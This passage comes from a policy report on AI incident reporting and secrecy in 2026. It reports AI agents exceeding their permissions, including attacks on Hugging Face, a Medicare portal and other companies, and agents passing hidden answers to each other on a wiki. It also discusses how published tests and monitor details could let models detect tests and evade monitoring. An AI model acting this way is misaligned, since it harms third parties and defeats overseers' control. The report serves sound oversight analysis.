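After a company reports, the AI Office decides what to do next. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission expects companies to be precise about their planned fixes, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said reports were "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people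 when those powers began.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

The Act does not require the AI Office to publish incident reports, or companies to send them to victims. Article 78 requires the office to keep what it receives confidential. The Commission can share information with non-EU governments only under confidentiality agreements. Even basic facts can be kept confidential. For example, the Commission would not say when OpenAI reported the German wiki incident.

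### A federal design: the AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred.

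The bill covers far more than the state laws do. Developers would have to report models that try to evade oversight, deceive their operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report credible attempts to steal model weights, and dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons development or automated AI research. The same would apply to serious incidents that only luck or an outsider prevented. Behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it would be exempt, provided the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in production.

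If the models were covered, the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been reportable, and the warnings before it might have been too. One OpenAI team saw some of those warnings in late May, so the company might have owed a report in early June, more than a month before the breach. But a seven-day deadline helps only if staff recognise the warning signs and pass them on.

Reports would include any known attack route, software vulnerability or safeguard failure, and developers would have to add to them as they learned more. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

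If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving it. For other reports, the limit is 30 days. The Secretary would have to tell ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the House minority leader, both Senate party leaders, and the chairs of three committees in each chamber. The Secretary would not have to give them the report itself. The list leaves out the senior minority-party member of each committee. Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and Josh Hawley, who all demanded answers from OpenAI in 2026, hold none of the listed posts.

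Everyone else would have even less access. The bill places the reports under FOIA's exemption 3 and blocks release under state and local disclosure laws. Unlike SB 53, it does not require even an aggregated public report.

The bill would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar governments from using its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act on a report to contain a danger, and a court could still hold a developer liable using independently obtained evidence. These protections give companies a reason to be candid. The public-records exemption may too, but it also keeps reports from people who do not intend to sue.

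The bill refers to classified material only in requiring the Secretary to set up, within 180 days, procedures for protecting "sensitive, classified, controlled, or security-relevant information". It does not require an unclassified summary, provide for a classified annex for Congress, or specify when officials should classify a report. It also leaves unclear whether a report that a developer must write for the Commerce Department counts as information produced "for" the government. Officials would have a stronger argument for classifying a required report than a voluntary one. The bill also lets the Secretary share reports with intelligence agencies, which could classify their own analyses.

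### Other federal proposals

Members of Congress have also proposed three broader measures: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

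The proposals would put that regulator in different positions after an incident. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could not find that a company had broken one. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before one of the models had reached that stage. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have promised mandatory incident reporting, but their announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), did not specify who could read the reports. The proposal was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

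The earlier paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggested that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. If a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid, and then caught someone using it to do so, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency could help contain the damage, examine the model and the developer's documents, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

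This definition covers near misses without a casualty threshold, and developers decide much of what counts before anything goes wrong. But it gives them a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledged this and suggested that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, although Ortega noted that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

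Under this scheme, other developers would at least learn what they had to change. None of the three state laws requires officials to share lessons from one company's incident with its competitors.

### What companies tell each other

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a private, voluntary agreement to share safety information. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise a model or its safeguards, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests, monitoring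 and incident response plans.

The agreement lets companies exchange exploitable details that they could not safely publish. If the freight company's attacker had used a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer could warn five competitors without making the method public. But the agreement is voluntary, and it does not include the freight company, smaller developers or academic researchers. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements but does not say what they were. The Forum is also exploring ways to share information with governments.

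The Forum wants mandatory reporting to be narrower than Arnold and Llerena do. It argues that broad definitions would give officials too many minor reports, and that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It thinks near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels. Its members have an obvious interest in this position because they are the companies that would have to report, but the worry about volume is reasonable. Arnold and Llerena address it by keeping most reports short and allowing periodic or aggregated reporting for less urgent events. Their approach seems better, since officials would want to know about near misses such as the message board before a breach happens.

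### Who can read the reports

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who else may receive it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Aggregated information from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies | Aggregated information from 2028 |
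| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Aggregated information by 2029 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Non-EU governments, under confidentiality agreements | No required publication |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Other federal agencies; ten congressional leaders are told about it | No required publication |
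| Frontier Model Forum | Participating companies | Possibly governments in future | No required publication |

Under all of these arrangements, a report can stay secret without being classified, and so without the safeguards that come with classification. The state exemptions cover the whole report, so they keep the unread mailbox secret as well as the flaw in the freight company's software.

Victims have no right to these reports either. If the AI Incident Reporting Act had been in force in June 2026, OpenAI might have had to tell the Commerce Department about the Medicare portal within a week of realising what its agent had done. Neither OpenAI nor the department would have had to tell Australia.

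The aggregated reports may add little. The threshold is so high that California might review one incident in a year, or none, and officials would struggle to describe a single incident in detail without identifying the company. A developer can still publish its own account, because the exemptions apply to the copies that officials hold.

SB 53 lets large developers redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security from the safety frameworks they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not apply this selective approach to incident reports.

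## What has the US government kept secret about frontier AI in 2026?

In 2026 the US government built a system for testing frontier models and kept most of it out of public view. President Trump ordered a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, the White House did not publish the framework under which companies submit models for testing, and the Commerce Department's testing centre stopped releasing its assessments. This secrecy covers tests, thresholds and procedures, but there is much less evidence that officials have classified what they know about any particular AI incident.

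### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It deals largely with protecting government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. It also calls for a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers AI models and gave officials 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework.

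The order classifies the benchmarking process that officials use to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also does not require officials to publish the threshold or name the models that pass it.

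The order allows officials to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a university researcher could see a result, but it does not define when sharing is appropriate. Any government report that draws on the benchmark's results can also be secret.

The order gives no specific reason for classifying the benchmark, though its general aims include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The benchmark may also be classified because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, or because the test tasks might reveal software flaws or techniques that the NSA wants to keep secret. These are good reasons to hide the contents of the test, but weaker reasons to hide which models have passed the threshold.

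The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a dangerous pathogen would not make a model a covered frontier model. A model below the threshold could still cause an incident.

The second part of section 3 is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include operators of critical infrastructure. This limited release may come before the public release.

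Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order does not specify whom the nondisclosure terms bind, but they are conditions on the government's access, so they are probably meant to protect the developer's secrets. They could also keep an incident secret without any official classifying it. If government testers had been watching when the AI that attacked the freight company left its test environment, the terms might have stopped them from telling the public.

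Nothing in the order requires a developer to report an AI incident or an agency to publish one.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what that section authorises, so officials can still use powers they have under other laws, and they soon did. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Schiff's proposal to require approval before release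 would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

A licensing law would normally set out the standard a product has to meet, but here the threshold is classified, and the public can see a decision only if the company or the government announces it.

### The framework that companies could read but not copy

The administration sent a draft of the framework to companies, which returned their edits. In early August, the administration presented the final version at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. So the companies that were supposed to follow the framework were working largely from memory. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework.

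Axios' sources said the final version contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. This was a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during internal testing only a few weeks before the August meeting. The sources spoke only about public reporting, so their account does not rule out a confidential arrangement for telling the government.

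The sources also said that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or how officials defined a covered frontier model. One said the definition was little more than the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The NSA may have had a precise threshold and not told the companies, or it may not yet have settled on one. Outsiders cannot tell which, which makes it harder to judge how carefully the government is examining these models.

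A White House official told Axios that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into practice. That might explain a short delay while the details were changing, but not why companies could not keep a copy of a version the White House had already finalised.

The framework may not be classified. The order requires a classified process only for the benchmark, and the administration was willing to send a draft of the framework to private companies. This evidence is not conclusive, since some company employees hold clearances and could have handled a classified draft. If the framework is unclassified, the White House withheld it without having to identify any damage to national security.

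Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, tried to get the documents through a FOIA request and then a lawsuit, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal is good evidence that the administration intended to keep the framework from the public and was not just slow to post it.

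Exemption 1 would justify a refusal like this one only if the material were properly classified. Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, should not cover general rules such as which office a developer should contact. Under either exemption, the agency should release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, and a requester can ask a judge to review what it withholds.

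### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By August it had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to its new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

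There are several possible explanations. The June order moved the testing of hacking ability into a classified process in which the NSA's director makes the main decision, so CAISI's staff may now handle material they cannot publish. Officials may have worried that the reports contained exploitable detail, or disliked their findings about particular companies. CAISI may also have been short of staff. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. It lost one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. But members of Congress were asking about a sudden stop, which looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of capacity.

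CAISI had little legal obligation to keep publishing. The Commerce Department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

The centre's new name, CAISSI, stands for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and uses "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term for artificial intelligence. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

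Critics of the arrangement fear that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. The former officials described who the staff report to, which is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

The informality is itself a problem, however. When an agency has a formal supervisor, Congress knows whom to question about an instruction. An informal request to soften or delay a report might leave no written record for a later FOIA request to find. The halt to publication makes this worse, because outsiders have no new reports to compare with the results companies announce.

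### A channel for telling the government about incidents

The administration began asking for incident reports in October because an Anthropic model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

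*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

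The White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The instruction to disclose therefore seems to rest more on political pressure than on any specific legal duty, but the pressure is considerable. Michael has said he would use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Developers have reason to take this threat seriously after what happened to Anthropic in June.

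The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, published voluntary guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Hoefer, the guidance's central term is "super intelligence control incident", which covers cases where an agent does something substantial that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the restrictions or human supervision its operator imposed. This counts as an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions that result mainly from an attacker manipulating the agent.

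The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

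This is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The messages OpenAI's agents left each other in May would probably have counted as an incident or a near miss. A developer that followed the guidance would also produce the causal findings that California's form does not require. But the guidance is voluntary, and the findings go to government agencies, including an intelligence agency.

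*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at a November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Task force members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

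It is still unsettled whether the public will see any of these reports. Officials have presented the channel as a way to warn the government, and the published accounts of the October and November meetings contain no mention of a plan to release the reports or summaries. A developer could still publish its own copy, but the agencies' analyses would belong to the government. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the Director of National Intelligence and so already oversees agencies that routinely classify information.

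A memo dated December 7 may bring in more reports without making them more public. It gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are expected to propose ways to shield companies from the liability that a voluntary report could create, though the companies would still have to fix the flaws (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*).

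An agency could promise not to use a report against the company that filed it and still publish the main findings. Companies would probably resist this, because anyone suing them could read the published version, and, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what the engineers knew and when. If companies will volunteer reports only on condition of confidentiality, the administration will have to choose between receiving more information and publishing more of it.

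The task force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. Auditors might see incident findings that the public cannot, but what they could say about those findings would depend on their contracts with the companies.

### The models the administration is said to have rejected

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He added that it was not entirely clear why officials kept it hidden.

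The claim is plausible, but little published evidence supports it. VandeHei named no models, gave no dates and did not say who told him. Some of the cases may not be secret. The two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department forced off the market in June were "pulled back", and so, in a looser sense, was GPT-5.6. If he was counting those, the number of hidden decisions could be small, though his reference to unreleased models suggests there were other cases too.

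In the same article, VandeHei reported that the administration had asked companies to pause research that might help break widely used encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency denied slowing AI and disputed reports that it had requested a pause. The denial is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's account of delayed models, though it could be technically correct if the NSA only gave advice and another part of the government made the decisions. A list of reviewed models with the date of each decision would largely settle the matter, but neither side has produced one.

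VandeHei called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking" and argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test top models for serious weaknesses. That may well be a good reason to involve the NSA, but it does not mean the outcome of each review has to be secret.

If officials did reject a model, they presumably concluded that it had a dangerous ability or inadequate safeguards. That conclusion would matter to people outside the government, because a developer can still use a model internally without releasing it to the public. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. Other internet users might reasonably want to know that a company is running a model the government considered too dangerous to release.

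### Has the government classified the findings of any incident?

None of the official documents and press reports described here names an AI incident whose findings are classified, though such findings may exist.

OpenAI published its own report on the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face breach, and let METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. Where findings about other incidents stayed hidden, the known cause was usually a company's decision rather than the government's. For example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

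The pattern arose partly because most of the known incidents began on company computers during company tests, so the developers held the logs and the government had no power to classify them. Agencies could have classified their own analyses of the agents that reached government websites. But the State Department said publicly that its systems had not been compromised, and the Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its systems, so at least some of the basic facts are public.

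The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, and an incident that only the government noticed might leave no public trace. Classified incident findings are most likely to come from the NSA's benchmark tests and from models running on military or intelligence networks, which outsiders cannot see. If an agent escaped its limits there, its logs would be on government systems, and officials would have a far stronger claim to classify them than they would have had with the logs from Hugging Face.

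## What harm could publishing the technical details do?

People who want to keep incident findings secret make five arguments. Attackers could repeat a method before defenders have fixed the flaw. Rivals could prepare for a test once they know what is in it. Disclosure could expose an intelligence source or spoil an open investigation. Companies may be more candid if what they say stays confidential. And some findings are themselves dangerous discoveries. These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy, and the encryption findings of 2026 are relevant to nearly all of them.

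Researchers had asked the models to look for weaknesses, and no harm is known to have followed, so those findings did not come from an AI incident in the strict sense. But an incident investigation can turn up the same kind of information. For example, the agent in the freight company case might have got in through a previously unknown weakness in encryption.

### The encryption findings

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working independently, found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. VandeHei reported that over the summer the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough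 computing power.

The government then asked the companies to pause. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026), that Anthropic had held off on such research since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November. Barrett reported that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm the request but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle this work and who sees the results.

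On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office gave the public its first official account. They said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming who had made the discoveries.

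Together, these documents disclose that the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and that the government's post-quantum standards do not share them. They also recommend that everyone move to those standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and nobody officially named the affected algorithms. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" or work out how long users went without a warning.

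It is not clear that any of this is classified. The companies made the discoveries, so before classifying them, officials would have to show that the government owned or controlled the information. The secrecy seems to rest on agreements. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that he understood the people who know the details to be sworn to secrecy. Reuters' sources said the NSA had proposed security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a "first look" at significant findings, and one source said some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work. Rules like these would strengthen an argument that the government controlled later findings.

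### Attackers can be faster than repairs

A published method reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, and attackers often need less time to use it. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's incident response business Mandiant, found that for flaws exploited in 2023, attacks began an average of five days after a fix came out, compared with 32 days in 2021–22 and 63 days in 2018–19. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a government list of those under active attack. The samples differ, so the five-day and 55-day figures are only roughly comparable. Both reports predate the AI models of 2026, which have probably made attackers faster still.

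Secrecy would not have closed all of that gap. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found that about 32% of the flaws it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been under attack on or before the day of public disclosure. Attackers were able to exploit those flaws without a public warning, before victims had received one. Releasing a fix also reveals much about a flaw, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. For ordinary software, then, the practical choice is how long to wait before publishing.

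The wait before publishing should depend on who uses the flawed system and how long it takes to repair. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which proves that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing half of them makes the keys far easier to break.

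Anthropic could publish the details because nobody had deployed HAWK, so an attacker who read the paper would have had no bank or website to use it on. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), and that completed the repair.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose judging such cases by whether publication does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how much effort publication would draw towards finding a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. They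 warn against simply copying the software industry's disclosure practices in AI research, because a software company can often send out a fix, while many harms from AI have no equivalent fix.

With HAWK, every consideration on the defenders' side favoured publication, but the encryption findings are a harder case. The post-quantum standards already provide a good solution, but adopting them means changing an enormous number of servers, devices and programs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of money and engineers, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small firms will probably take longer. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, anyone able to use them would have had many months to do so.

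Some of the damage cannot be repaired. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's press release, which warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If someone copied a company's messages in 2026, those copies stay vulnerable however quickly the company upgrades. This is a good reason to keep the method secret for years, but also to warn people early, because each day of delay lets adversaries collect more messages.

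Anthropic made a different choice about another discovery that autumn. According to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026), it shared a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards privately in November, then published it on November 30. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Systems were already moving to those standards, so deployment alone did not determine the choice. Whether anyone could use the result against a system in service seems to have mattered more.

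Officials cannot keep the name of an encryption method secret for long if they want people to replace it, and this warning revealed part of what they were withholding. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Soghoian described how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, used the guidance to infer which family of algorithms was probably affected. Others suggested the same family, citing briefings or private sources. All this happened within days. The inference may be wrong, and knowing which algorithms are weak is far from knowing how to break them.

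### Preparing for a known test

A safety test loses much of its value once the people or models being tested know what is in it. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and limit their pollution properly only during those tests. An AI developer could similarly tune a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could adjust a harmful request until it got past a published filter.

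Publishing technical details about AI carries a risk that car regulators did not face. Developers train models on public text, so a detailed account of a test may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then recognise the test without anyone intending it. Agents can also pass answers to one another, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki for roughly two months. An incident report that explained exactly how a monitor caught an agent could therefore make the same monitor less reliable next time. This risk is also one of the better reasons for the government to classify its benchmark of hacking ability.

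The argument for secrecy, though, covers little beyond the test questions and the workings of the monitor. Exam boards publish the syllabus and last year's paper but keep next year's paper secret. AI testers can likewise publish what a test measures and how a model scored, write new questions regularly, and keep a reserve that no developer has seen. Researchers helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the cars did not detect test conditions. Varying the conditions helped more than hiding the official procedure would have.

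Keeping tests secret also hides their designers' mistakes. Irregular explained that its invented company name matched a real web domain, so other testers could avoid the same error. That explanation would not have helped any model score better.

### Sources and open investigations

Governments sometimes learn of an incident through methods that would stop working if they were revealed. In May 1927, British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its ciphers, and British codebreakers lost access to its diplomatic messages for years, as the historian Christopher Andrew recounts in *Secret Service* (1985). An agency that announced a break-in it had seen only by watching a foreign server would similarly risk losing its access to that server.

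Findings about the government's own weaknesses can be just as sensitive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported an American official's account of a test in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems. A list of those flaws would help a foreign spy until someone fixed them, and might still help afterwards if it showed how the systems were built. But the official could still disclose that the test had happened and that the model had found flaws.

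An open criminal investigation is a reason to delay publication, because a suspect who reads what investigators know can destroy evidence or leave the country. American securities rules already allow for this, with a time limit. A publicly traded company can postpone disclosing a serious cyberattack if the Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extending it requires another determination. Hugging Face published most of the basic facts within days, even though it had gone to law enforcement.

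Outsiders can rarely check this argument. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may have its own reasons to keep a flaw quiet. Soghoian pointed out that only people with access to classified information can know whether the agency had found the encryption weaknesses first. If it had, it might have lost a way to read other countries' messages by announcing them. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to leave the decision about such a flaw to the NSA alone.

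Most of the incidents of 2026 came to light through company logs, a volunteer moderator and independent researchers, so the argument that publication could expose intelligence sources does not apply to them.

### Would companies tell the truth in public?

An engineer who expects a lawyer or a journalist to read a report will write it more carefully, and may leave out the most useful part. The best evidence that confidentiality helps comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

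The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who sent it for more detail, and then remove anything that would identify that person. The system has received more than two million reports.

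The FAA has promised not to use these reports in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the relevant authorities without removing the names.

NASA publishes many of the aviation safety reports it receives, after removing the names of people and airlines and blurring the dates. Anyone can search the database and read pilots' own accounts of how they misread a chart or were too tired to notice an alarm. NASA also alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter. Readers can therefore learn what caused an incident but not who was involved. Nearly the reverse happened with many AI incidents in 2026, when the public learned whose agents were involved but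 not why they misbehaved.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from confidentiality and how much from the waiver. The reports also can't be used to estimate how common a mistake is, because filing is voluntary. In AI, removing a company's name from a report would often fail to hide its identity, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Removing names would protect individual engineers better. An engineer could report that an alarm was going to an unread mailbox, and a neutral body could publish the lesson without revealing who reported it.

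The encryption findings give the candour argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about serious weaknesses while the matter was still private, and they might have been slower to do so if officials had been required to publish everything immediately. But their openness also set the companies back. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of research. A company deciding whether to report its next discovery will remember that pause, even if it is promised confidentiality.

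In aviation, confidential reporting supplements public investigation. When people die in a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its conclusions, even if the airline objects. The aviation example is therefore a much better argument for keeping a near miss confidential than for withholding an account of the breach of another company's systems.

### When the discovery is the danger

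Under all the arguments so far, the details could still be published safely later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a harder problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He listed many kinds, three of which matter here.

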